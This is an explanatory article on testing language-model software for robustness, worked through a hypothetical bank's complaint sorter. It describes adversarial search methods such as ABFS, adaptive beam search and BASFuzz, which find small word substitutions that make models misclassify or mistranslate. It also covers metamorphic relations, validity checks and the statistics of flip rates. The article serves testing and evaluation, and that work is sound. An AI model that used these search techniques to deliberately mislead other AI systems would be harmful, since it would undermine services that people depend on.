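| Film reviews, Llama-2-70B | 49.9% | PWWS, 51.0% |

Three of the four cases involve the largest model, Llama-2-70B. Except in the first case, the methods performed almost equally well. On Llama-2-70B, the more elaborate search did not improve the success rate, though it changed fewer words than the more successful method each time.

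The same figures show that ABFS succeeded half as often against Llama-2-70B as against Llama-2-13B on the same film-review task, so the 98.1% is a poor guide to language models in general. The comparison between models isn't perfectly even, either, because Xiao and colleagues adjusted the maximum number of queries according to how the model responded, and a longer search gives a model more chances to fail.

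### Keeping several candidates at once

AORTA comes with its own search method, adaptive beam search. A beam search keeps a fixed number of the best texts in each round, the beam width, and discards the rest. The adaptive version changes this number as it goes. With a minimum of one and a maximum of six, the next width is

width = 5 × (share of candidates that lowered the confidence) + 1

so if three of five candidates lowered it, the program keeps four texts in the next round.

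An ordinary beam search can't return to a text it has dropped. Xiao and colleagues therefore added backtracking. The program saves the best text found so far and, if that text is better than the worst one in the current beam, swaps it in. In the invented example, suppose the program keeps one text per round and changes "shop", then "used", then "Someone". Replacing "shop" with "store" gives a confidence of 0.82, and then replacing "used" with "utilised" raises it to 0.84. Backtracking restores the text with only "store" changed, so the next replacement produces the failing combination of "store" and "Somebody".

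Backtracking helped more than adapting the beam width on news articles, the longest texts in the study. With Llama-2-13B, a standard beam search succeeded on 47.6% of the articles. Adapting the width alone raised this to 52.5%, backtracking alone to 66.5%, and the two together to 74.6%. An early mistake does more harm in a long text because the program makes many more replacements that build on it.

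The paper reports an average success rate of 86.1%, but the 15 rates in its own results, for the same tasks and models as in the ABFS study, average 81.5%. Both figures are above the 74% for ABFS, but adaptive beam search sometimes makes heavier changes to the text. On news articles with Mistral-7B, it succeeded on 98.1% of texts and changed 9.1% of the words, while Xiao and colleagues report 43.4% and 0.8% for ABFS. The shares of words changed include the words of the fixed instruction. A tester who wants texts that customers might plausibly write could reasonably prefer ABFS despite its lower success rate.

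### Searching when the output is free text

*BASFuzz* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests translation programs by searching for input changes that push BLEU below 0.2. BLEU is a score from 0 to 1 for how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference translation. It replaces confidence in a category as the search target, because a translation program doesn't choose from a list of categories. *BASFuzz* counts each score below 0.2 as a failure, although a correct translation in different words can also score low. In the paper's opening example, a small change to a German contract clause caused the program to translate permission to terminate the contract as an obligation to terminate it.

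BASFuzz takes replacement words from a multilingual version of WordNet, including synonyms and broader and narrower terms, and uses a language model's word representations to select the ten closest. Its search combines a beam with simulated annealing, which sometimes keeps a worse change because it may lead to a better one. At the annealing step, BASFuzz always keeps a text that does more damage than the original. It keeps a text that does less damage with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the shortfall, as a negative number, and T is a "temperature" that falls over time.

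With the published settings, a text whose BLEU is 0.1 higher than the original's has a 90% chance of surviving at the starting temperature of 1, and an 84% chance after ten rounds. This filter lets most texts through, so the program selects mainly by trimming the beam. It also widens the beam when its candidates' scores are spread out, and usually carries the best text so far into the next round.

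The experiments covered translation into English from Czech, German and Russian, again with five open models and 1,000 texts per setting. BASFuzz succeeded on 77.7% of texts on average. The 90.3% in the paper's abstract is its best single result, for German with Llama-3-70B. When Xiao and colleagues adapted their earlier methods to the same task, adaptive beam search averaged 62.9% and ABFS 58.7%. A plain greedy search averaged only about 5%, much worse than it did in classification.

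The closest competitor was MORPHEUS, an older method that changes the forms of words. It succeeded on 72.4% of texts but changed 17.4% of the words, against 3.7% for BASFuzz. A tester who copies the BASFuzz method should first remove any sentence whose unaltered translation already scores below 0.2, or the results will count failures that the search didn't cause.

### Models that don't reveal their confidence

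ABFS and adaptive beam search need a confidence score after every change, but many commercial interfaces return only the model's text, without the probabilities behind it. AORTA prompts the model to include confidence scores in its response, so the search can run on ordinary text output. For film reviews, the prompt tells the model to write only the label followed by its confidence in each label, to three decimal places.

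This creates a new problem for the bank, because its own instruction asks only for a category. A tester who adds a request for confidence scores is testing a different instruction, and the model may classify some messages differently under it. The scores may also be unreliable. Xiao and colleagues blame unstable or incorrect confidence scores for some of the clumsier test cases they obtained from Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The tester can still use the altered instruction to search for failures, as long as they run every text the search returns through the unaltered software before counting it as a failure.

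Another option is to search on an open model and try the resulting texts on the closed one. This works to some extent between open models. Of the texts that ABFS found to mislead Llama-2-13B, between 61% and 82% also misled Llama-2-70B, depending on the task. With BASFuzz, between 84% and 90% of the texts that made Phi-4, a 14B model from Microsoft, fail also made Llama-3-70B fail, but only 49% to 66% of those found on Llama-3-70B worked on Phi-4. Texts found on an older model may therefore miss many of a newer model's failures. A search on a substitute model also can't find weaknesses that only the bank's model has.

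A more basic limitation is that the results are old. The classification studies used models from 2023 and early 2024, and the translation study used models from 2024. Companies now build on far more capable models. The search methods still apply to these, but the reported success rates are not forecasts for a service that the bank would launch today.

### From "a failure exists" to "customers will meet it"

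Even on a current model, a high success rate at finding failures by search would not show how often customers would encounter one. For the same set of changed inputs, a perfect search's success rate is never lower than the failure rate that random sampling estimates, but it can be higher by almost any amount.

A film review with 20 replaceable words and 25 synonyms for each has 500 versions with one replacement and 118,750 with two. If only one of these versions fails, a perfect search counts the review as a failure, but a tester who samples the versions with equal chance would hit the failing one about once in 119,000 draws. If every review in a collection were like this, the test success rate would be 100% and the sampled failure rate would be below 0.001%. If a large share of the versions failed instead, both rates would be high, so the test success rate alone can't distinguish the two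 cases. To tell them apart, a tester would have to draw at random from the same synonyms that the search uses.

Xiao and colleagues claim that ABFS's test cases can resemble real user input more closely than those of earlier methods. This may be true of individual texts, but it isn't true of the collection as a whole, because ABFS selected every text for its effect on the model.

The bank should use random sampling to decide whether the service is good enough to launch. From the weighted failure rate and the number of messages per month, it can work out how many fraud reports would reach the wrong team and whether its staff could catch them. Sampling also takes far fewer model calls. The bank's plan needs about 3,500. ABFS used 365 to 442 queries per successful case on Llama-2-13B, so a search over 300 messages at that rate would take more than 100,000.

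Search is worth the extra effort when one bad wording can do a lot of damage. For example, a consumer website might publish a template letter for reporting card fraud, which thousands of customers then copy word for word. If the software misfiles that letter, its low failure rate on other wordings won't help them. Search is also worth the effort when users can keep trying until something gets through, as attackers do. Developers can also use it to collect examples of failures before they change the instruction, because random sampling finds few failures in a fairly good service.

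The bank can combine the two methods by checking what the search finds against its logs. If the search keeps returning texts with "store" in place of "shop", the tester can count how many customers write "store", draw a random sample of their messages and see how many the software misfiles. The software may sort nearly all of them correctly and fail only on the unusual combination that the search found. If it misfiles one in ten, the search has helped the bank find a group of customers who may have appeared too rarely in the original sample for anyone to notice the problem.

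## Deciding whether a changed answer is a real failure

Random sampling and search both produce a list of changed messages that the software appears to have sorted wrongly. Some of these aren't failures. If a new word turned a fraud complaint into an ordinary question about a card payment, the software was right to change the category. Before counting a failure, the tester has to check that the changed input still has the same correct answer, and then that the software's answer is wrong.

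### "Boosting" and "dampening"

The opening example in *ABFS* fails the first check because "dampening" reverses what the news item says about investors' optimism. ChatGPT's label changes from positive, with 95% confidence, to negative, with 70%, and Xiao and colleagues warn that this could lead investors to sell needlessly. A careful reader might call the item mixed, since it still reports a rise in the markets. But the tester has no grounds for insisting on "positive", so the changed label is not evidence of a defect. Xiao and colleagues themselves write that these edits contradict the aim of testing small changes that preserve meaning.

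False alarms like this one matter more as models improve. Suppose a program makes 1,000 changed messages, and 20 of them now belong in a different category. A model that sorts 95% of messages correctly will misfile about 49 of the other 980. It will also sort about 19 of the 20 correctly, but a tester who still expects the old category will record these as failures too. False alarms then make up 28% of recorded failures. If the model is right 99% of the time, there are about 10 real failures and 20 false alarms, so false alarms make up two-thirds of the total.

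A search makes the problem worse because it looks for any change that lowers the model's confidence in the old answer, and reversing the meaning of the input is a very effective way to do that with a competent model.

### What the automatic scores miss

Testers often use automatic scores to screen changed texts because reading thousands of them takes a long time. The simplest score is the change rate, the share of words that differ from the original. Xiao and colleagues count the fixed instruction in the total, so their change rate is lower than the share of words changed in the user's text alone.

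On film reviews with Mistral-7B, they report a change rate of 0.931%, or one word in 107. The reviews are much shorter. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an average of 19.2 words for a dataset of sentences from the same collection of reviews. Every successful case changes at least one word, so the inputs must average at least 107 words, assuming the rate is measured in words. More than 80 of those words would then come from the instruction. Changing one word in a 20-word review changes 5% of it.

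The dilution applies to every method in the comparison, so it doesn't explain why ABFS has a lower change rate than PWWS. But a developer could halve the change rate by writing a longer instruction, even if the user's text stayed the same. Testers should report separate rates for the instruction and the user's text. Even then, the rate doesn't show which word changed, so losing "never" from the stolen-card message counts the same as losing "please".

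Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Xiao and colleagues treat a lower perplexity as a sign of more natural text, and ABFS averages 49.5. But "dampening investor optimism" is as ordinary a phrase as "boosting investor optimism", so perplexity can't detect the reversal.

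Perplexity is also a doubtful measure of naturalness. When Xiao and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced words at random, the successful film-review cases had a perplexity of 47.3, compared with 50.5 for WordNet synonym replacements. Few readers would find the random edits more natural, although the lower figure covers only the 1.5% of reviews where those edits succeeded. Customers' real typos raise perplexity, so a tester who removed all high-scoring texts would lose many of the messages that the typo test needs.

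Embedding similarity compares meaning more directly. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the tester calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction. This works well for spotting garbled text. In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) multiply the share of changed answers by the similarity of the original and altered inputs. In their example, a moderate alteration changes 33% of answers and has a similarity of 0.87, so it scores 0.29. An alteration that reduces "All good for purpose" to "All od fr purpe" changes 68% of answers but has a similarity of only 0.11, so it scores 0.07.

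Sentences with reversed meanings are harder to catch because they share most of their words with the original. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MeTMaP* with groups of three sentences. In one group, the first sentence calls something "sorta disappointing", the second says the same thing in a different structure, and the third keeps the original structure but replaces "disappointing" with "upbeat". The best of 203 combinations of embedding model and distance measure was 41.51% accurate. Wang and colleagues built the sentences to be difficult, and newer embedding models may do better. Still, a high similarity score is weak evidence that a one-word change left the meaning intact.

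Some tools combine several scores. *AEON* (2022) automatically scores test cases for language quality and how well they keep the original meaning, with a separate cut-off for each task. Before filtering, human raters gave its 500 test cases an average of 2.627 for consistency with the original, where below 3 counts as inconsistent. The cases that passed the filter had better human scores and fewer false alarms.

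A tester can also use a language model to judge whether the correct category is still the same. A model judge can detect a reversal that similarity scores miss, but its errors can hide real failures. If the judge is the model under test, or a close relative, it may make the same mistake as the software. If both put a changed fraud complaint under card payments, the tester would conclude that the change altered the correct category and discard a real failure as an invalid input. The bank should use an unrelated model as judge and have people check samples of what it accepts and rejects.

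### Published test cases, judged again

People are better judges of what a customer's message means, but their answers depend on what they are asked. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking people to rate, on a five-point scale, how far they agree that the change preserves the meaning, and requires an average of at least "agree". For a sorting service, it is more useful to ask which category the message belongs to, because a message can lose some of its meaning and still clearly be about fraud.

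Asking whether people would label both texts the same way can lead to a different conclusion from asking whether the replacement words preserve the meaning. In *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, people gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs from another dataset. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people judged individual replacements. For every method in the study, they tended to disagree that the meaning was preserved, whether or not they saw the surrounding text.

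*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger check, in which 378 people judged more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of films and services. Nine published word-replacement methods had produced the altered reviews, and every altered review had misled a small classifier. Participants put 28.14% of the altered reviews in a different class from the original. They disagreed with the dataset's label for 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for roughly 17 percentage points of the 28.14%.

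Participants chose the original label for only 55.4% of the texts altered by BAE and CLARE, which both use a language model to propose replacement words. Guessing between positive and negative would give 50%. The rate was 74.8% for PWWS. For TextFooler it was 85.9%, which wasn't significantly below the rate for unaltered reviews.

The PWWS result is relevant to ABFS because both methods take their synonyms from WordNet. ABFS changes fewer words, so a larger share of its texts may be valid. Xiao and colleagues report change rates and perplexity, which they consider more reproducible than human evaluation, but they do not report any human check of the labels. Their 98.1% success rate on film reviews is therefore an upper limit on the share of reviews for which ABFS found a real failure.

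A method with a good average score can still make gross errors. IGA had the best score of the nine methods in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, at 87.5%. But *TCAB* (2022), a collection of altered texts, contains a case in which IGA replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" and turned a negative text into a positive one.

Human writers can make the same mistake. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people replaced words to make a classifier change its answer, and succeeded about half the time. Independent readers found that only 58% of the successful texts still had the intended sentiment. The bank's staff won't be trying to change the answer when they reword complaints, so they should preserve the meaning more often, but someone else should still read their versions.

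One safe approach is to discard every doubtful text. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) kept an altered text only if at least four of five annotators agreed on its label and that label matched the original. Its full curation process removed roughly 86% to 96% of the generated texts, depending on the task. The removed texts include some on which the annotators disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate how many had changed their meaning. A rule this strict gives a clean test but may remove the hard messages that real customers send.

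### The bank reviews its messages

Suppose the first batch from the bank's plan contains 1,060 changed messages. Two complaint handlers read each message and choose a category, without seeing the original message or the software's answer. The tester mixes in some unaltered messages to see how often the handlers disagree about those too.

The handlers reject 60 messages, 41 because they choose a different category from the original or can't agree on one, and 19 because they think no customer would send them. The remaining 1,000 go into the test. If the tester had kept the 41 and the software had moved 30 of them to a new category, the tester would have counted 30 false failures.

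Reviewing only the messages that the software seems to get wrong would bias the result, although it would be quicker. The tester would remove invalid messages from the failures but leave them among the passes. Some of those passes would be errors, because the software kept the old category for a message that now belongs in a new one.

### Checking outputs without labels

Once a changed message has passed the review, its correct category is the same as the original's, and the tester can compare the software's answer with that category. The comparison should follow the surrounding program's rules. If that program accepts "Fraud." with a capital and a full stop, the test should too.

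The bank also has thousands of old messages that nobody has labelled. A metamorphic relation allows the tester to use them. Cho and colleagues write such a relation as an implication, which for two inputs is

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the software, x₁ is the original input and x₂ is the changed one. If the inputs are related as Rᵢ describes, the outputs must be related as Rₒ describes. When they aren't, at least one output is wrong, as long as the relation holds for that message.

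Most relations require the output to stay the same. For example, two paraphrases of a message should receive the same category. Cho and colleagues used this relation to find an error in a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was asked to decide whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 correctly answered "neutral" for the original pair, but after a paraphrase it answered that the second sentence followed from the first.

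For other relations, the output should change. If a tester adds "I have since found out that my husband made the purchase, so there was no fraud" to the stolen-card message, its category should no longer be fraud. The tester must be sure that the added text changes the correct answer, just as a sameness relation requires an edit that doesn't change it.

### How many violations are real

Cho and colleagues reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. They implemented 36 of these in LLMorph and applied them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model based on Mixtral. These models are now old, so the error patterns are more useful today than the scores.

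On average, 18% of about 561,000 tests violated a relation. The rate was 12% for answering questions and 32% for naming relations. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three models, at 14%. Keyboard typos caused violations in 21% of tests, and simulated scanning errors in 15%. The highest rate, 80%, came from swapping two names in a one-directional relation, such as parent and child, where the answer should reverse.

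Many violations were false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked a sample by hand, taking up to three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, and judged 62% to be real errors. (The paper gives the sample size as both 937 and 967.) Multiplying the 18% violation rate by 62% suggests a real failure rate of about 11%, but this is rough because the sample gave rare and common violations equal weight. *LLMORPH* reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task.

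The most common cause of false alarms was a bad change to the input. One rule for misspellings turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, which many people would also struggle to read. In other cases, a change meant to alter the answer was too slight to do so.

Repeating the test doesn't remove these false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran about 99,000 violations nine times, and 28% of them occurred in all ten runs. Of the violations they had judged real, 21% occurred every time, compared with 23% of the false alarms. Among false alarms caused by a bad input, 46% did, presumably because the input is equally bad on every run. A tester who keeps only the most repeatable violations may therefore keep a larger share of the invalid ones.

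### Relations that don't fit every input

Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, present MMT4NL, a framework with nine types of test. Its definition of a relation includes a function g that describes what should happen to the output, so the tester expects P(f(x)) = g(P(x)). In this notation, P is the model and f is the change to the input. When the answer should stay the same, g does nothing. The nine types include these eight:

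| Type | Example of a change | Expected effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | "I'm so tired" becomes "I'm so exhausted" | None |
| Named entities | "I'm so tired" becomes "Jane is so tired" | None |
| Negation | "common to find a penguin in Miami" becomes "not uncommon" | Reversal |
| Vocabulary | The penguin question gains the word "quickly" | None, or an adjustment to the context |
| Fairness | "a penguin" becomes "a female penguin" | None |
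| Robustness | "tired" becomes "tried" | None |
| Temporal | The speaker adds that she is unsure how things were before | None |
| Semantic roles | "Is a penguin in Miami commonly found?" | None |

The negation example is wrong because "not uncommon" means roughly the same as "common", so the answer should stay the same. A model that understands the double negative would fail this test, and one that reacts only to the word "not" would pass.

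The fairness relation can also fail on particular inputs. Racharak and colleagues use a dataset that includes the question of whether the main character of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* could join a Masonic lodge. The expected answer is no, because the lodge admits only men. If the tester replaced Alice with a boy, that reason would no longer apply, and the correct answer might change. Racharak and colleagues therefore limit the relation to cases where the demographic detail doesn't affect the task, but someone still has to identify those cases.

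The framework summarises results as a pass rate, the share of tests passed. Racharak and colleagues applied the framework to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 records for sentiment and 50 for question answering. At that size, one faulty example in a test type can shift the pass rate by two percentage points.

### Choosing which relations to run

Every relation adds calls to the model, and the 36 in LLMorph could form nearly 69 billion different groups, even before a tester applies two changes to the same message. Hyun and colleagues therefore use a search program to choose the group. It starts with random groups of single and combined changes, measures how many failures each group finds and how many tokens the model reads and writes, then recombines and alters the better groups to make new ones.

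One study compared four search algorithms with random selection, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. MOEA/D struck the best balance between finding failures and limiting cost, but it also took the most computation. Two kinds of change did particularly well across tasks: replacing letters with similar-looking ones, and replacing words with synonyms that fit the context.

This kind of search can favour relations that produce false alarms. Suppose one relation yields 200 apparent failures, of which 30% are real, and another yields 100, of which 90% are real. The first looks twice as productive but yields only 60 real failures, while the second yields 90. Multiplying the score by embedding similarity, as Hyun and colleagues do, lowers it for garbled inputs but not for fluent inputs whose meaning has been reversed. The bank could instead have people check a small sample of violations from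 each relation and rank the relations by real failures per call. It should also keep the relations that match what its customers do, even if they reveal few failures.

### Comparing free-text answers

The bank's sorter returns a category name, so two answers are easy to compare. If the bank later uses a model to write replies to customers, the tester will have to decide whether two differently worded replies are equivalent.

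LLMorph compares answers by embedding similarity. By default, it treats two answers as equivalent at a score of 0.8 and as different at 0.4. Cho and colleagues chose these values by hand on preliminary results to keep 75% of the real failures, so the comparison missed a quarter of them even on those results.

It also produced false alarms. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the comparison failed to match "unknown" with another way of saying that the passage gave no answer. In naming relations, 24% occurred because several answers were correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, but the program treated a change from one to the other as an error.

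Whether an answer is right can also depend on the instruction. In one of LLMorph's examples, a passage defines a cirque as the area where a glacier forms, and the question is which features glaciers form. GPT-4o answered "unknown", but after the tool added random spaces, it answered "cirque". Glaciers do carve cirques, so the second answer is wrong only because the instruction limited the model to the passage. A judge that sees both answers without the instruction could easily mistake "cirque" for the correct one.

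Embedding similarity would be risky for the bank's replies. "We have blocked your card" and "We have not blocked your card" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings, while "Nobody can use the card any more" means much the same as the first but shares few words with it. A better method is to give a model judge the customer's message, the instruction and both replies, and ask whether each reply contains everything in the other that the customer needs to know. The judge has to check in both directions because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a sentence that loses a detail still follows from the original, but the original no longer follows from it. A check in one direction could therefore miss that one reply leaves out the deadline for disputing the payment.

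The tester should measure the judge's errors before relying on it. Two complaint handlers could compare 100 pairs of replies, including some that differ only in a date, an amount or the word "not". The tester can then count how many real differences the judge misses and how many harmless rewordings it flags as real differences.

### When every answer is consistently wrong

A sorter that answered "other" to every message would pass every test that checks whether the output stays the same, but it would be right about only 50 of the bank's 300 labelled messages.

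Ordinary models show a milder version of this problem. Cho and colleagues used labeled datasets, so they could count how often a relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong. This happened in about 27% of tests, though the figure is partly due to poor matching between free-text answers and labels. The rate was still 23% on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the model chooses among three labels and the comparison is exact. The model's original answer was wrong in about 29% of tests on that task, so the relations missed roughly four in five of those errors.

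In about 11% of all tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed. Many of these are errors that appear only after the input changes, so a tester who checks only the original messages would miss them.

Relations that require the output to change would catch the sorter that always answers "other", but not one that consistently swaps two categories, sending fraud reports to the fees team and fee complaints to the fraud team. That sorter's answers would still change or stay the same when they should. The bank can find this fault only with messages whose correct category it knows, such as its 300 labelled originals. It can then run relations on the unlabelled logs and, as Cho and colleagues suggest, have people label the messages that violate them.

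## Measuring robustness and its uncertainty

With labelled messages, the tester can count errors. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the 1,000 changed messages left after the handlers' review are misspelt versions of 1,000 different originals. The software sorts 920 of the originals correctly, but only 880 of the misspelt versions. Pairing each version with its original gives these counts:

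| | Misspelt version right | Misspelt version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 860 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 60 |

### Four ways to score the same test

Accuracy fell 4 percentage points, from 92% to 88%. If every customer typed like this, the bank could expect to misfile about 40 more messages per thousand.

The four-point drop is the 60 newly wrong messages minus the 20 newly right ones, out of 1,000. The flip rate adds the two counts instead, giving 80 in 1,000, or 8%, and shows how often the result depends on the customer's typing. The same drop could have come from 40 newly wrong messages and no newly right ones, a flip rate of 4%, or from 120 and 80, a flip rate of 20%.

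These flips are changes in correctness. Some testers instead count any change in the output, including a move from one wrong category to another. If all 60 messages that were wrong both times had moved this way, the bank's flip rate would be 14%. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) count changed answers. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Sanvito and colleagues propose a "sensitivity" measure for classification that also tracks changed predictions.

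When each message has several changed versions, or variants, the tester can calculate two more measures. The worst result over k variants is the lowest accuracy for any one kind of change. If accuracy is 91% in lower case, 91.5% with padding and 88% with typos, the worst result is 88%. The share of messages right under all variants counts a message only if the software sorts every version of it correctly. This share can't be higher than the worst result, and it is usually lower because different messages fail under different changes.

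| Measure | Calculation | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Accuracy on originals minus accuracy on changed versions | How many extra errors to expect |
| Flip rate | Share of messages whose result changes | How often the result depends on the way a customer writes |
| Worst result over k variants | Lowest accuracy among the k kinds of change | How well the service works under the most damaging kind |
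| Share right under all variants | Share of messages with every version right | How many messages the software sorts correctly in every tested form |

Figures built on different measures can't be compared. One supplier might report a four-point drop in accuracy and another an 8% flip rate for the same software. The last two measures also depend on k. Suppose the tester makes five sets of typos (k = 5) and accuracy is 88% on each. If the same 120 messages fail every time, the software gets 88% of messages right in all five sets. If failures were independent, it would get only 53% right in all five, and only 28% right in all of ten sets. The test success rate of a search extends the same idea, because the search looks for any failing version among a huge number of candidates.

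### How certain a four-point drop is

Another 1,000 messages would give a slightly different drop. To find out whether chance alone could explain this one, the tester can use McNemar's test, which considers only the messages whose correctness changed. If typos made no difference overall, about half of the 80 changes would go each way. With b newly wrong messages and c newly right ones, the statistic is

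(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 20)² / 80 = 20

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 20 or more about one time in 100,000. Some researchers use slightly different versions of the test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the gap between b and c before squaring it, which would give the bank a value of 19.0. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) calculates the exact probability, as for a run of coin tosses, which is safer when only a few results change.

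The test does not show how large the effect is. For that, the tester needs the standard error of the drop, where n is the number of messages:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(80 − 1.6) / 1,000 = 0.89 points

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 4 gives a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 5.7 points. A tester who treated the originals and the misspelt versions as unrelated samples would get a wider interval, 1.4 to 6.6. Pairing removes much of the variation that comes from some messages being harder than others.

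Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes a similar comparison between two models on 164 programming problems. When accuracy is about 50%, the models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to distinguish the difference from chance, or by 8 points for a paired test. Pairing and also averaging several runs per problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

The bank originally planned to use only 300 messages for most kinds of change. With the same pattern of flips, the interval would be about 0.8 to 7.2 points. For the 60 messages in dialect or non-native phrasing, it would be roughly −3 to 11 points, so the test could easily miss a real four-point loss. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for calculating, before a test, the smallest difference it can reliably detect. Halving the width of an interval generally takes four times as many messages.

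Several versions of one message also provide less information than the same number of separate messages, because software that mishandles one version of a complaint may well mishandle another. If the 1,000 versions came from only 300 originals, the margin of error would be between 1.7 and 3.2 points, depending on how alike the versions' results were. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, accounts for this by repeatedly drawing originals at random, keeping all the versions of each, and recalculating the result. The spread of the recalculated results gives the interval.

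The bank also tests 11 kinds of change. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. The same library can correct for this with Holm's procedure, which sets the strictest threshold, here 0.05/11, for the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the others. The typo result would still be significant by a wide margin.

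### Running the same messages twice

The bank's plan sends each original message twice, so that the tester doesn't blame typos for ordinary variation between runs. If 30 of the 1,000 results change from right to wrong or wrong to right on the second run, the repeat-run flip rate is 3%. If 16 of those are newly wrong and 14 newly right, accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Random flips mostly cancel out in the accuracy drop, but they all count towards the flip rate.

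Subtracting this baseline from the 8% for typos leaves about five percentage points, although this estimate is rough because a borderline message might flip for either reason. If the repeat run had also flipped 8%, the bank would have no evidence that typos made individual results less stable, even though they lowered accuracy. The bank should therefore report both rates. The baseline is also uncertain, since 30 flips in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate of about 2.1% to 4.3%.

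Repeat runs differ partly because a model can choose its next token at random. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects this choice. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable token, but results can still vary. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) examined this instability with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, in tests that included 20 identical runs on college mathematics. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) studied it in the analysis of customer feedback, a task close to the bank's, and kept the prompt, texts and configuration fixed to separate the instability from the effect of rewording.

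The size of the baseline depends heavily on the task. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ran 150 tasks ten times each at temperature zero, testing whether models called the right software functions with the right arguments. Depending on the model, between 0.7% and 2.7% of tasks changed between right and wrong across the ten runs. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests models on web development, 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between two such runs with one model and 12.7% of 820 with another. Writing a working web application takes many steps, so a small early difference has more chances to grow.

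The audit also compared four harmless ways of presenting each request, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. Its abstract gives the variation from these changes as 11 to 58 times the variation from repeat runs. But this ratio compares differences on individual tasks with differences in the average score over all 150, and averages naturally vary less. The paper's appendix also gives the repeat-run variation for individual tasks, which allows a fairer comparison. Converted into flip rates, the figures are approximately:

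| Model | Same wording, two runs | Two different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

For Llama 3.3 70B, a typical change of wording altered no more results than simply running the test again.

Testing whether one feature of a message matters requires a baseline of paraphrases that leave that feature unchanged, because repeat runs alone are not sufficient. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender produced almost the same rate, 14.1%, so the first result does not by itself show sensitivity to gender. They also reanalysed an earlier medical study with paraphrases as the baseline, and only 5 of 120 tests for effects of gender and writing style were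 significant. Their method can find a real effect, since it did detect gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

If the bank wants to know whether the software treats dialect speakers worse, it should likewise compare dialect versions with neutral rewordings that change about as many words. Where it can, it should also compare the model's probabilities, because the flip rate misses changes that leave the category the same, such as a drop in confidence in the correct category from 95% to 85%. Yang and colleagues found that comparing probabilities detected effects much more reliably than counting flips.

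### How Brittlebench works

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, apply many of these ideas on a large scale. The project comes mainly from Meta, which published it in March 2026 and revised it in October. It takes six existing multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then makes 15 kinds of change to the questions, in four groups:

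- **Word-level changes** add typos, drop very common words, put spaces around punctuation, insert runs of spaces, and merge or split words.
- **Padding** adds quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt.
- **Added context** gives the model a persona, makes an emotional appeal or adds an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrasing** changes the vocabulary or the syntax, or rewrites the question freely.

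The main experiments cover GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

Some of Brittlebench's default settings are severe. Each word has a 50% chance of receiving a typo, far above the rates in the typing studies. Padding adds five characters at each end. The space-insertion program adds one to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten, which hardly any customer would do. Brittlebench is therefore closer to a stress test than to a forecast of errors in daily use.

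Romanou and colleagues checked whether typos, dropped words, merged words and split words, the four word-level changes most likely to damage a question, still let a reader reach the expected answer. For each combination of benchmark and change, three experts read 35 examples and GPT-5 judged 100, for a total of 2,400 GPT-5 judgments. GPT-5 rejected five examples and judged that the other 99.8% kept the crucial information. The rejected examples included some with damage to phrases such as "greater than" and some with missing words such as "of", which left a calculation ambiguous.

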